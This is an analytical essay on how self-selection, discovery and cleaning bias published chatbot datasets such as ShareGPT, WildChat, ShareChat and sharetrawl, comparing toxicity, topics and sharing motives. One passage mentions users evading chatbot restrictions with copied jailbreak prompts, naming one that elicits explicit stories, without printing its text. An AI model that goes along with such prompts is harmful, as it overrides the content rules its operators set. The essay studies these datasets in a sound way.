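Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, used a commercial Microsoft detector to look for names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details in samples of English WildChat conversations and in 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. Most conversations in both collections contained something the detector recognised, usually the name of a person or an organisation. The overall pattern was similar, although one would expect people not to publish chats that reveal a lot about them.

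This is weak evidence that sharers were careless. The WildChat team had already removed many personal details before releasing its log, so the original conversations contained more than the detector found. The detector also mislabels code such as "object.id" as web addresses, which inflates the count for ShareGPT, and many of the names it flags in WildChat belong to characters in stories. The same researchers then looked for sensitive subjects that such detectors miss, including sexual preferences, drug use and mental health. That would have been a better test of what sharers keep to themselves, but they ran it only on WildChat.

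Mireshghallah and colleagues compared what people were trying to do. GPT-4 assigned each conversation to one or more tasks, and manual checks found an average accuracy of 89%. Explanation, information retrieval and code generation were much more common in ShareGPT, while WildChat had more storytelling and role play. Mireshghallah also points this out in the lecture slides *Oversharing with LLMs is underrated*. Mireshghallah and colleagues think the skew in ShareGPT probably arose because users chose which conversations to share.

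The amount of coding in ShareGPT could also be due to who its users were. Someone who installs a browser extension for ChatGPT within months of its launch is likely to be a programmer, and would publish plenty of coding chats even if they picked chats at random. WildChat's users probably lean towards IT as well, yet coding makes up only 6.7% of the English conversations its team classified, compared with 61.9% for creative writing and other writing help.

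A few users account for much of the storytelling in WildChat. Story generation was the most common task in the dataset, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only one conversation per IP address and dropped prompts that began the same way, explanation was the most common. Comparisons between the average ShareGPT chat and the average WildChat chat therefore partly reflect the habits of WildChat's most frequent users.

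Such comparisons can be fragile. Suh and Chang found role play in 7.6% of ShareGPT conversations and 3.0% of WildChat conversations, the reverse of the earlier result. They used a different classifier and removed duplicates. ShareGPT's conversations are also longer, so each can include more tasks.

### How much of the toxicity gap sharing can explain

Yan and colleagues see a low toxicity rate as a visible effect of self-selection, because people do not publish chats that embarrass them. This is plausible for ShareGPT, since the extension sent the user's profile picture along with the chat, and few people want theirs shown beside a sexual fantasy. But that does not establish how much of the 38-fold gap self-selection explains.

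The gap can be written as a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\text{WildChat's rate}}{\text{ShareGPT's rate}} = A \times S \times C \approx 38.$$

$A$ is the toxicity rate in WildChat divided by the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use. $S$ is the factor by which sharing lowers the ordinary rate, and $C$ is the factor by which downloading and cleaning lower it further. Sharing explains the whole gap only if $A$ and $C$ both equal 1. In that case, an unflagged message would be about 40 times as likely to be published as a flagged one.

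$A$ is probably well above 1. Anonymity probably attracted some of the toxic chats, and Mireshghallah and colleagues add that people may have used WildChat for forbidden requests so that OpenAI wouldn't ban them. One group also used prompts copied from the internet to get around the chatbot's restrictions. One of these prompts, Narotica, instructs the model to write explicit stories and appears 3,903 times in the log, from only 211 users.

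WildChat has the highest toxicity rate of the six datasets its team compared, even though its users knew they were being recorded. Yan and colleagues warn that observation can make users behave more respectably than they would in private. If that happened in WildChat, other influences outweighed it.

Still, some of WildChat's sexual content may reflect ordinary chatbot use rather than the gateway. *AI Fiction in the Wild* argues that erotic use of chatbots is common, and that companies may have hidden it in their own statistics under broad headings such as content creation. Without a rate for ordinary ChatGPT use, $A$ cannot be estimated reliably.

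LMSYS-Chat-1M gives some idea of how much toxicity can vary when no one chooses what to publish. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, a user message was flagged in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.2% with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and 22.8% with the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna. The rates differ about tenfold, although all three models were on the same website under the same terms of use. Perhaps a few heavy users discovered that the larger Vicuna would write whatever they asked for.

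There are also good reasons to think $C$ is above 1. LMSYS removed conversations as inappropriate, and its script also had a rule to delete any chat that mentioned OpenAI. That rule would have deleted every chat that used the Narotica prompt, which mentions OpenAI's content policies twice. Sexual requests are also among those ChatGPT refuses most readily, so people who deleted chats with refusals from their copies would have removed many flagged user messages too. Nobody has measured how many such chats these rules removed, and it is uncertain which rules applied to the copy the WildChat team used.

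The gap is smaller in a different copy of ShareGPT, which had been cleaned of HTML. Suh and Chang used this copy and had a language model label each conversation by topic. The model found adult or illicit content in 1.8% of the ShareGPT conversations and 10.4% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a difference of about six times, compared with 19 times in the WildChat team's table. The cleaning may not explain the whole change, because the two measurements differ in several other ways, such as one counting conversations and the other messages.

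Their figure for WildChat, only 4.6%, is probably too low. Their file contains about 200,000 fewer conversations than the WildChat team reported. The 2025 release omits toxic conversations, and if the missing ones were left out for the same reason, the file lacks most of the toxic conversations that the comparison is about.

Other published chats are also evidence against a very large $S$. Yan and colleagues found a toxicity rate of 2.9% for user messages in ShareChat, about 18 times ShareGPT's. If publishing always reduced toxicity 38-fold, the chats ShareChat's users chose from would have had an impossible rate of 110%.

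Neither $A$ nor $C$ has been measured, so $S$ can only be calculated from assumed values. If the gateway quadrupled the rate of flagged messages and cleaning removed three quarters of those in ShareGPT, $S$ would be 38/16, or about 2.4. If $A$ and $C$ were both a little above 6, $S$ would be 1 and sharing would have made no difference. If both were larger still, people would have been more likely to publish a toxic chat than an ordinary one.

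That last possibility has some support, because the extension's developers asked for people's "wildest" conversations. In ShareGPT, the toxicity rate for answers is 1.75 times the rate for user messages. The ratio is 1.3 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.86 in WildChat. People who enjoy getting ChatGPT to say something outrageous and then publish the result would produce a high ratio. Deleting the chats in which it refused would also produce one.

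*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat to compare political conversations in different places. It sensibly declines to estimate how often chatbot users in general discuss politics, because none of the three is a random sample. The same caution applies to toxicity. The WildChat team's figures show that its copy of ShareGPT contains very few sexual messages for a model to learn from, but they cannot show how reluctant people were to publish such chats, or whether they were reluctant at all.

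## Archived share links: the Washington Post sample, ShareChat and sharetrawl

Every chat in ShareGPT passed through one browser extension into one database. ChatGPT and its rivals have since added their own share buttons, and nobody outside those companies has a complete list of the links. Collectors have to search the web for them, so what they find depends on where and when they look.

### How a share link becomes data

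A user may post a share link on a forum or send it to one person, but collectors can find the link only once it appears somewhere searchable. So far they have relied mainly on the Wayback Machine, which saves pages that its crawlers reach by following links and pages that people submit. It is therefore more likely to hold a chat linked in a public post than one sent to a colleague.

In August 2025, the investigative newsletter Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations there. Their article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), warns that pressing "share" also created a permanent, searchable record. That probably happened to only a small minority of shared chats. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 110,000 chats is one for every 6,400 users after more than two years of sharing.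 ShareGPT alone reportedly held nearly three times as many by June 2023.

The archive's contents also change. *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that OpenAI had just removed nearly 50,000 shared chats from Google's results, ending a "short-lived experiment". But the archive's director, Mark Graham, said OpenAI had not asked the Wayback Machine to exclude its share links, and that he would probably honour such a request. Hakan's *Edition 5*, a newsletter issue about downloading archived pages, later noted that the ChatGPT chats no longer seemed to be accessible. Anyone who repeated the search after that would have got a different dataset.

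For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues used an automated browser to open each page they found, click to reveal hidden content, such as the reasoning that Claude displays on request, and save the conversation as structured text. The clicking suggests that the browser opened the live pages rather than the archived copies. If so, the corpus lacks any chats that users had deleted before the browser visited.

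Cleaning also changed the text. Suh and Chang found redaction tags and similar markers in 50.2% of ShareChat conversations, compared with 0.8% of those in the first large WildChat release. Yan and colleagues treat web addresses as personal details and remove them, which may partly explain why Biswas and Lin found an address in the text of only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search service that routinely cites its sources, and 2.5% of WildChat's. Some of Perplexity's sources are stored in separate fields of the data, so a model trained on the text alone would learn to imitate Perplexity's answers but rarely give links.

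Archived share links hold a tiny fraction of what people type to chatbots. ShareChat has about 542,000 exchanges with ChatGPT, spanning more than two years. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. ShareChat's ChatGPT exchanges are therefore equivalent to about one in every 33,000 messages from a single week.

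### The Washington Post's sample and OpenAI's usage study

In November 2025, The Washington Post published an analysis of archived ChatGPT chats. Its reporters downloaded 93,268 conversations, analysed the 47,000 in English and classified 500 of them by hand. They found more abstract discussion, factual lookups and practical tasks than OpenAI had found two months earlier in a study of ordinary use.

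OpenAI's study is the best available estimate of what people do with ChatGPT when they aren't choosing what to publish. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to label a representative sample of conversations, so no researcher had to read anyone's messages. The sample has 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. It covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out chats from people using ChatGPT through an employer, which can also be published.

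OpenAI's study provides an estimate of $p(x)$, the denominator needed to recover relative share rates. Dividing a category's frequency in the Post's sample by its frequency in OpenAI's study gives a frequency ratio, which here reflects discovery as well as sharing. But 500 chats are too few for precise ratios. If a category makes up a fraction $p$ of a random sample of $n$ chats, its 95% margin of error is about

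$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a sample of 500 chats, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for a category that makes up half the sample and 2.6 points for one that makes up a tenth. In OpenAI's study, 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection. If the Post's reporters had put 20 of their 500 chats in such a category, its share would be 2.1 times OpenAI's figure, with a range from 1.2 to 3.0. The margin covers only random variation in choosing the 500, not any bias in which chats reached the archive.

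The two studies also count different things. The Post's reporters classified whole conversations, while OpenAI's classifier labelled single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Someone who sends 50 messages about a programming problem in one chat adds one conversation to the Post's count and could add 50 messages to OpenAI's. Uses that tend to produce long conversations will therefore look rarer in the Post's sample, even if users publish every kind of conversation at the same rate.

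ShareChat allows a closer comparison because Yan and colleagues labelled individual messages with 24 topics that closely match OpenAI's, then grouped the topics under the same broad headings. The table below compares two of these headings, using only ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations.

| Kind of message | All consumer ChatGPT use | Published ChatGPT chats in ShareChat | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
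| Seeking information | 21.3% | 34.2% | 1.6 |
| Writing | 28.1% | 10.6% | 0.38 |

If nothing else differed between the two sources, a message seeking information would be about 4.3 times as likely to end up in ShareChat as a request for writing. That makes sense, because more than half of the writing requests in OpenAI's study were for editing or translating text that the user supplied, like the email to the landlord, and few people would see a reason to publish the result.

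The two studies used different classifiers, though. Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5, while Yan and colleagues used a much smaller Llama model, whose labels matched human labels on 82 of 100 test messages. The smaller model's errors are unlikely to explain the whole 17.5-point gap in writing, because nearly all of the 18% it got wrong would have to be writing requests labeled as something else. A smaller effect is quite possible, since the model labeled an average of 19% of messages from the five services "other" or "unknown", and some of those could well be writing requests.

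The choice of baseline date matters less for writing than for technical help. Writing fell from 34% to 24% of ChatGPT messages over the year that OpenAI studied, so the ratio is 0.31 using the start of the year and 0.44 using the end. Technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5%. ShareChat's average for technical help across the five services is 12.4%, which is about the same as ChatGPT's share at the start of the year and two and a half times its share at the end.

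The Post's finding about factual lookups fits with ShareChat, but its finding about practical tasks fits less well. Practical guidance makes up 28.3% of messages in OpenAI's study but less than 12.4% in ShareChat's five-service average. The Post's "practical tasks" may be a different category from OpenAI's "practical guidance", which includes tutoring and brainstorming.

The Post's results and ShareChat's are not independent, even where they agree. Yan and colleagues found ShareChat's 102,740 ChatGPT chats through the Wayback Machine, as the Post did. If the archive held only the 110,000 chats that Digital Digging counted, the two collections would have at least 86,000 in common. The true overlap may be smaller, because the archive's holdings changed and different searches can turn up different links. But it is probably large enough for any oddity in what the archive saved to affect both.

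### Length and toxicity in ShareChat

Conversations in ShareChat average 4.62 turns, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.61 in the 2025 WildChat release. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 turns, while *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports an average of about 6 in complete chat histories that heavy users obtained under European data-protection law. Since WildChat conversations are unusually short compared with those histories, and published chats aren't unusually long, the gap between ShareChat and WildChat doesn't establish that people publish the chats they put the most work into.

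Most of the conversations are also more similar in length than the averages suggest. The median is two turns in ShareChat and one in both logs. Suh and Chang also trained their classifier to identify whether a conversation came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat. Given only the number of turns, it was right 36.4% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Given only the user's first message, it was right 68.8% of the time, so what people ask about is a much better clue to the source than how long they keep talking.

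ShareChat's answers average 1,115 tokens, about twice as many as WildChat's. Yan and colleagues cite this as another effect of self-selection, but ShareGPT's answers were shorter than WildChat's in the previous section's comparison, even though users chose those chats too. A simpler explanation is that ShareChat's answers come from different services and, in part, from newer models. They average 1,230 tokens for ChatGPT but fewer than 600 each for Perplexity and Claude.

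The evidence on toxicity is mixed. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, which Yan and colleagues describe as lower than in existing collections. That is less than half of WildChat's 6.05% but almost the same as LMSYS-Chat-1M's 3.08%. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a check of 1,000 examples, so its margin of error runs from about 2.0% to 4.1%. There is no good evidence that user messages in ShareChat are less toxic than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where nobody chose which chats to publish.

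The services within ShareChat differ from each other more than ShareChat differs from WildChat. The tool flagged 1.3% of user messages to Perplexity and 4.0% of those to Grok, a threefold difference among chats that users all chose to share. A corpus with more Perplexity searches would look cleaner without any change in what people were willing to publish. The choice of classifier matters as well. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 6.4% of Claude's answers, the highest rate of the five, but OpenAI's tool flagged 3.1%, which is below the average for all five services. (ShareChat has only 946 Claude conversations.)

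Yan and colleagues also tested whether toxic answers occur in the same chats as toxic prompts. Within each service, prompt toxicity and answer toxicity have a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.66. People who publish a chat because the answer is outrageous will therefore tend to add outrageous prompts to the corpus too.

### The observer-effect argument

Yan and colleagues argue that chats published afterwards have an advantage over consent-gateway logs. People who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently, usually in ways that make them look better (the observer effect, or Hawthorne effect). *Bowling with ChatGPT* makes the same criticism of WildChat. People who publish a chat normally decide to share it only after the conversation, so the decision can't have influenced what they typed.

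Publishing a chat afterwards doesn't change its wording, apart from redactions, which is an advantage for studying how people phrase things. If being recorded makes people more polite, it could affect every message in a log, and reweighting the chats wouldn't recover what people would otherwise have written.

It is less of an advantage for studying how common each kind of chat is. Let $o(x)$ be the factor by which recording changes the number of chats of kind $x$ that people have. The fraction of that kind in the log is then

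$$p_{\text{log}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,o(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,o(x)},$$

which is the selection formula with $o(x)$ in place of the share rate $s(x)$. One person avoids an embarrassing question because researchers are watching. Another asks it in private and never publishes the answer. Both leave the same gap in the data.

The argument also assumes that people don't plan to publish a chat before they have it. But someone who opens Grok to produce a funny screenshot for their friends has an audience in mind from the first message. The user isn't thinking about researchers, so the chat is free of the observer effect in the narrow sense, but they are still performing for their friends. Nobody has measured how many published chats began this way.

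Yan and colleagues admit that they have exchanged one bias for another. They call the two kinds of collection complementary, say that neither is a ground truth, and recommend using both to triangulate. That requires some idea of the direction of each bias. If recording and publishing both reduced the number of sexual chats, and nothing else affected the rates, the true rate would be at least as high as the higher of the two measurements. But WildChat also attracted people who wanted sexual content, which raises its rate, so the true rate for ordinary use could be above WildChat's, below ShareChat's or anywhere in between.

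### Political chats

The clearest difference between ShareChat and the logs is in politics. For *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Ziwen Zu used GPT-4.1-mini to label user messages in all three collections. The paper defines politics broadly, to include getting help with a government form as well as arguing about an election. The model agreed with human coders on 85% of 3,000 test messages.

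| | ShareChat | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats: political content | 18.7% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Chats with one user message: political content | 16.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Chats with eleven or more user messages: political content | 28.7% | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| Political chats: user takes a stance | 27.8% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

If WildChat were a fair baseline and sharing and discovery explained the whole gap, a political chat would be 6.7 times as likely to end up in ShareChat as any other chat. A political chat in which the user takes a stance would be 4.3 times as likely to end up there as one in which the user doesn't.

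Length doesn't explain the difference. Longer conversations contain more politics in all three collections, but among chats with a single user message, politics is still six times as common in ShareChat as in WildChat.

The mix of services doesn't seem to be enough to explain why 18.7% of ShareChat's conversations are political, either. About 72% of them are with ChatGPT. If these were political only as often as WildChat's, 58% of the chats with Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude would have to be political to bring the total to 18.7%. That is hard to believe, even though people do ask Grok and Perplexity about the news, so published ChatGPT chats are almost certainly more political than the ones in WildChat.

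WildChat is a flawed baseline because automated translation jobs and similar prompts inflate its total. But even if half of its conversations were of this kind and none of those were political, 6.6% of the rest would be political, which is about a third of ShareChat's rate.

Zu also compared how often people take a stance in political chats in ShareChat and WildChat. The gap is 19.6 percentage points, or 16.9 after adjusting for model group, language, length, topic and the purpose of the conversation. He attributes the difference to the audience, since people are more likely to circulate chats that are interesting or that express who they are. This is probably right, but some of the 16.9 points may be due to how the links were found. An archive that follows links from public posts will pick up the chats that people use in online arguments and miss those that they email to a colleague.

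Published political chats contain more opinions, but not necessarily angrier ones. Zu had the model rate the emotional intensity of each stance from calm to hostile, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had the highest average. If people published political chats mainly because they were outrageous, we would expect ShareChat to score highest.

### Success rates in published chats

Yan and colleagues use ShareChat to compare how well the services meet users' requests. They had a language model list what the user wanted in each conversation and judge whether the chatbot had provided it. Claude fully met 88% of the requests, ChatGPT 83%, Gemini 77% and Perplexity 67%. The model's judgments matched the human consensus about 87% of the time.

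Showcase bias could distort this ranking of chatbots. If ChatGPT users published their successes three times as often as their failures, and Perplexity users published both equally often, ChatGPT's true success rate would be about 62%, below Perplexity's 67%. Perplexity users could plausibly be less choosy, because someone sharing a search result may only want to pass along the information, while someone sharing a long ChatGPT session may be proud of it. Without the unpublished chats, it is impossible to tell whether the ranking would hold.

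Perplexity pages include view and share counts, which ShareChat preserves. Researchers could use these to check whether success rates differ between chats that many people saw and those that hardly anyone opened. This would show what appeals to viewers, but it would still leave out the chats that users kept private.

### sharetrawl and the effect of where collectors look

By September 2026, *sharetrawl* had grown to 244,484 conversations from nine services. Its maintainers credit 75,226 of the links, or 31%, to ShareChat's list and the rest to their own searches. To label the conversations for harm, they use a cheap model to screen all of them and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, to score from 0 to 100 those that the first model passes on. Conversations that score 50 or more are flagged. To check how much the screening misses, the maintainers had the stronger model score 2,000 of the conversations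 that the first had rejected, and it flagged one.

| Service | Chats in ShareChat | Chats in sharetrawl | Growth | Flagged in sharetrawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 114,198 | 1.1× | 4.13% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 80,297 | 5.6× | 10.37% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 18,967 | 2.6× | 3.49% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 17,696 | 1.0× | 2.28% |
| Claude | 946 | 7,936 | 8.4× | 7.31% |
| Four others | 0 | 5,390 | | 6.2% |
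| Total | 142,808 | 244,484 | 1.7× | 6.15% |

In about a year, the number of Grok chats rose more than fivefold, while the number of ChatGPT chats rose by only 11%. This is probably because ChatGPT links became harder to find after OpenAI removed them from Google's results and the archived copies apparently went offline. It is very unlikely that ChatGPT users had almost stopped sharing. Some older chats may also have dropped out, since the links credited to ShareChat's list are only about half as many as ShareChat's conversations. If many of those were ChatGPT chats, the maintainers must have found more new ones than the 11% increase reflects.

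Changes in the mix of services can look like changes in behaviour. Weighting *sharetrawl*'s flag rate for each service by ShareChat's mix gives an overall rate of 4.5%, compared with 6.15% for *sharetrawl*'s own mix. Published chats would therefore seem to have become about a third more harmful even if nothing had changed within any service, because more of them came from Grok. The maintainers likewise attribute the lower flag rate among conversations they copied directly from ShareChat, compared with the rest, mainly to the mix of services.

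*sharetrawl*'s flag rates also measure something different from the toxicity rates for WildChat and ShareChat. Of the 14,998 flagged conversations, 12,564 are labelled "misinformation" and 1,921 "sexual", whereas sexual content accounts for most of the flagged messages in WildChat. A chat would add to *sharetrawl*'s count whether the user published it to show that a bot got something badly wrong or because they believed the answer and wanted to spread it.

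The labels cover the whole conversation, including the user's side, and only chats that someone shared and a collector found, so the 10.37% figure isn't the rate at which Grok produces harmful answers. Grok also relies heavily on recent material. In ShareChat it cites posts on X, the social network it is built into, more than three times as often as Wikipedia. If the judging model lacked information about a recent event, it may have labeled accurate news as misinformation, which would affect Grok more than most services.

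Conversation length could also contribute, because a longer chat has more turns in which something harmful could appear. Grok's conversations in ShareChat average 3.69 turns and Perplexity's 1.41. If every turn were equally likely to be flagged on both services, Perplexity's flag rate of 2.28% would rise to about 5.9% for chats as long as Grok's. But ChatGPT's conversations are even longer than Grok's, and their flag rate is less than half as high, so length can't be the main reason for the differences between services.

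The order of Grok and Perplexity matches ShareChat, where Grok's users also had the higher toxicity rate, but Claude's position does not. In ShareChat, OpenAI's tool flagged user messages to Claude about as often as those to ChatGPT, whereas in *sharetrawl* Claude's flag rate is nearly twice ChatGPT's. Between the two measurements, the number of Claude chats grew eightfold, new models came out, the collectors added new places to search, and the definition of harm changed, and any of these could explain the difference.

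ShareChat's ChatGPT chats start in May 2023 and its Grok chats in December 2024, so comparing the two services also means comparing different periods. In *sharetrawl*, about 45% of the conversations with a date are dated 2026. The maintainers use the date of the conversation or the date they captured it, whichever is earlier. If a page doesn't give the conversation's date, a 2024 chat captured in 2026 is dated 2026. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from older chats that were captured late.

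Researchers could separate some of these influences with data already in *sharetrawl*. For about 63% of the labelled conversations, it records where the maintainers found the link, such as a web archive, a code repository or a forum. Researchers could compare chats from the same service and month that were found in different places to see how much the place matters. The maintainers suggest breaking down the flag rates this way, but warn that some places supplied very few links. Many entries also identify the exact post or file where the link appeared, so researchers can sometimes read what people wrote when they shared a chat.

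## Why people publish a chat, and what that says about their preferences

Most shared-chat corpora contain only the conversation, so researchers have to guess why somebody published it. The benefits and drawbacks of sharing a chat often have little to do with how much the answer helped, so the published chats may not be the ones people found most useful.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a user considers how much an audience would enjoy a chat ($A$), how useful it would be to whoever receives it ($R$), and how much privacy they would lose by sharing it ($P$). A simple model of the share rate is

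$$s = \sigma(A + R - P - k),$$

where $k$ is a threshold that covers effort and the habit of not sharing, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns differences in reward into probabilities in a reward model. The table uses invented scores with $k = 6$.

| Chat | Usefulness to the user | $A$ | $R$ | $P$ | Share rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom note from a boiler | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Fix for a colleague's bug | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12% |
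| Explanation of a worrying blood test | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.03% |

Users are over 350 times as likely to publish the ransom note chat as the blood test chat, even though the blood test chat helped the user far more. They publish the bug fix chat at the same rate as the ransom note chat, but for a different reason.

The formula doesn't include the user's own benefit, which therefore affects sharing only through the other terms. People like to pass on answers that helped them, which raises $R$. But many of the most helpful answers concern private matters, which raises $P$, and the two effects can cancel out.

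Suppose half of a user's chats were useful, and 30% of the useful ones are too private to share. The user shares 1.2% of the other useful chats and 1% of the useless ones. They therefore share 0.84% of all their useful chats, and the probability that a shared chat was useful is $0.84/(0.84+1)$, or 46%. That is slightly lower than the 50% for a chat picked at random, even though this user prefers to share useful chats when privacy isn't an issue.

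The fact that a chat wasn't shared is almost no evidence of whether it was useful. With the same numbers, a chat that stayed private has a 50.04% probability of having been useful. In a preference rating, by contrast, somebody has read the losing answer and judged it worse.

### What people keep to themselves

Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) prints answers from people who tell AI things they would not tell other people. Health, money, sex and trouble at work come up often. One respondent got help with major surgery, and another, who deals with hair loss mostly alone, uses AI to find solutions. A third asked how to hide from their landlord that they had flushed wipes down the toilet. A few respondents wouldn't give details, and one asked why they would tell a survey something they don't tell other people. The printed answers are a selection, so they don't show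 how common such chats are.

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in the summer of 2023. One had given ChatGPT detailed information about a medical diagnosis and said he couldn't imagine his work or daily activities without ChatGPT. Others worried that people would find out they used AI at all. One participant didn't want his friend to know that ChatGPT helped with his homework, and another hoped her professors would never learn that it wrote her emails.

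Publishing even a dull chat can reveal something private. For example, a chat about editing an email would show that the sender had help. This may be one reason why writing requests are much rarer in ShareChat than in ordinary ChatGPT use.

The interviewers also planned to ask about sharing chats, including whether participants had used a browser extension or ChatGPT's own links, with whom and why. The codebook for the interview results has no category for the answers, so the study is good evidence about privacy risks but not about motives for sharing. Willingness to share also affected who was interviewed, because one person who qualified declined over concerns about sharing sensitive data.

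The privacy risk of publishing a chat depends on who could recognise the user. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, where people can post under pseudonyms. Posts about medical conditions increased substantially over the three years, and posts about mental health support and emotional attachment to ChatGPT began rising in May 2024. Evidently, people will tell strangers some things they hide from friends. However, a post can describe a medical chat without including the chat itself.

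### Motives for sharing

People share chats for at least six reasons, and only some of them favour good answers.

| Motive | Example | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Showing off | A working game from a single prompt | Good ones, or ones that look good |
| Amusement | The boiler's ransom note | Funny ones, including funny mistakes |
| Complaint | A citation to a court case that never happened | Bad ones |
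| Documentation | The chat behind a piece of code | Ones that worked |
| Asking for help | A bug that the chatbot couldn't fix | Failed or incomplete ones |
| Winning an argument | A ruling on a disputed fact | Ones that agree with the sharer |

If a developer counts every share as a vote for the answer, complaints and requests for help will count as praise.

### Links on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, is a good place to study why people publish chats because a share link there usually appears next to the related work. *DevGPT* (2023) introduced a dataset of these links, and several teams have since searched for more. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Li et al., 2025) covered the period up to June 2024 and kept 2,547 links. About three quarters were in code files or in commits (saved changes to a project).

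A programmer who links to a chat in a commit is probably recording where some code came from, since few people read commits for entertainment. People rarely credit the source of code they discarded, so such a link is better evidence that the chat was useful than a link in a joke thread.

Removing invalid results made documentation look more dominant, though. Only 56% of the 7,838 search results that Li et al. started with came from code files and commits, while 30% came from issues, the threads where people report bugs and discuss possible changes. They discarded 56% of the issue results as invalid, but only 1% of the commit results.

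A link can be invalid because the user cancelled sharing, but this probably explains only a small part of the 56%. Li et al. also counted malformed links as invalid. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) covered a similar period and excluded only 177 issues because of inaccessible links, leaving 1,012 in its final dataset. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that people often take back chats they posted in a discussion.

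People often post a chat in a GitHub issue as a possible fix before anyone has tried it, so even they don't know whether the answer is any good. For *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025), Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues collected 876 links from GitHub issues, analysed 686 conversations and found that not all of them were useful for resolving the issue. Telling whether these chats were more useful than average would require the ones that developers kept private.

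Developers also use ChatGPT to settle disagreements over pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that other developers usually review before accepting. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025) examined 42 chats in which developers wanted something explained, and in 24 of them the explanation was technical. Developers typically used these technical explanations as arguments in discussions with reviewers or to justify their changes. In another chat, a developer used ChatGPT's answer in an argument with a reviewer who wanted field names in "snake_case", a style that puts underscores between words.

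People with this motive choose chats for agreement over accuracy. If ChatGPT sides with users in half of their disputes and they post only those answers, it will seem to side with them every time. The same could be true of political chats in ShareChat, where users take a stance more than three times as often as in WildChat.

### Posts on Reddit

Reddit's ChatGPT forum, r/ChatGPT, is much more playful than GitHub. In *Interrogating AI*, Nikghalb and Cheng (2024) read a random sample of 372 posts from the forum's first six weeks. They classified 201 posts (54%) as playful, a category that included joking with ChatGPT, challenging it and tricking it. Only 47 posts were about practical uses, 17 of them about help with writing. The rest covered topics such as technical problems and product updates.

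Playful posts outnumbered practical ones by more than four to one. That ratio may not apply elsewhere, since ChatGPT was brand new and Nikghalb and Cheng chose Reddit partly because people often post playful content there. It also doesn't mean that people preferred playful chats in private. Someone might use ChatGPT for work all week and post only about the evening they spent trying to trick it. They would then choose a chat where the trick worked, sharing it because ChatGPT's answer was bad.

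Among the 5,568 posts that Dai and colleagues labelled as requests for help, complaints that ChatGPT wasn't working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while questions about how to use it fell from 61% to 26%. A chat attached to a newer post is therefore more likely to show ChatGPT failing at something the user thought it could do.

Dai and colleagues interpret the forum as a record of what users considered "worth posting about" at the time. They cite earlier research showing that novelty and strong emotion often drive social media posts. In a 2012 study, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman similarly found that New York Times readers emailed articles more often if they provoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less often if they were sad. Readers also emailed practically useful articles more often, which supports including $R$ in the model.

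If novelty matters, the chats people show off should change as chatbots improve. Posts about programming declined on r/ChatGPT, and Dai and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's abilities had become less surprising or that programmers had moved to specialised forums. But technical help was also shrinking as a share of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's usage study, so people may have posted less about programming because they were doing less of it in ChatGPT.

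Emotional chats show the opposite pattern. They make up only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's study, yet posts about them kept increasing on Reddit. Dai and colleagues conclude that knowing how often people use a chatbot for something isn't enough to tell how much that use matters to them. We can't calculate from their data how much more likely people are to post about such chats, because the 1.9% covers all ChatGPT users and the posts come from one forum.

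### Screenshots and links

Many people post a screenshot of a chat instead of a link. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) covers screenshots of social media posts rather than chats, but several of the motives it describes also apply to chatbots. People use screenshots to move content between sites, preserve evidence in case the original disappears, make jokes, and add comments. The paper gives examples of each motive but doesn't count how common it is. It also cites a survey in which the main reasons included documenting things, sharing funny posts and keeping evidence.

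Zaki and colleagues point out that screenshots are more visually appealing and easier to take in than links. A short joke works better as a screenshot because readers don't have to click, while a long debugging session is easier to read through a link. If people choose the format this way, collections of share links will miss many of the funniest chats. Showcase bias would then be weaker in ShareChat than on social media, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

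### Staged chats

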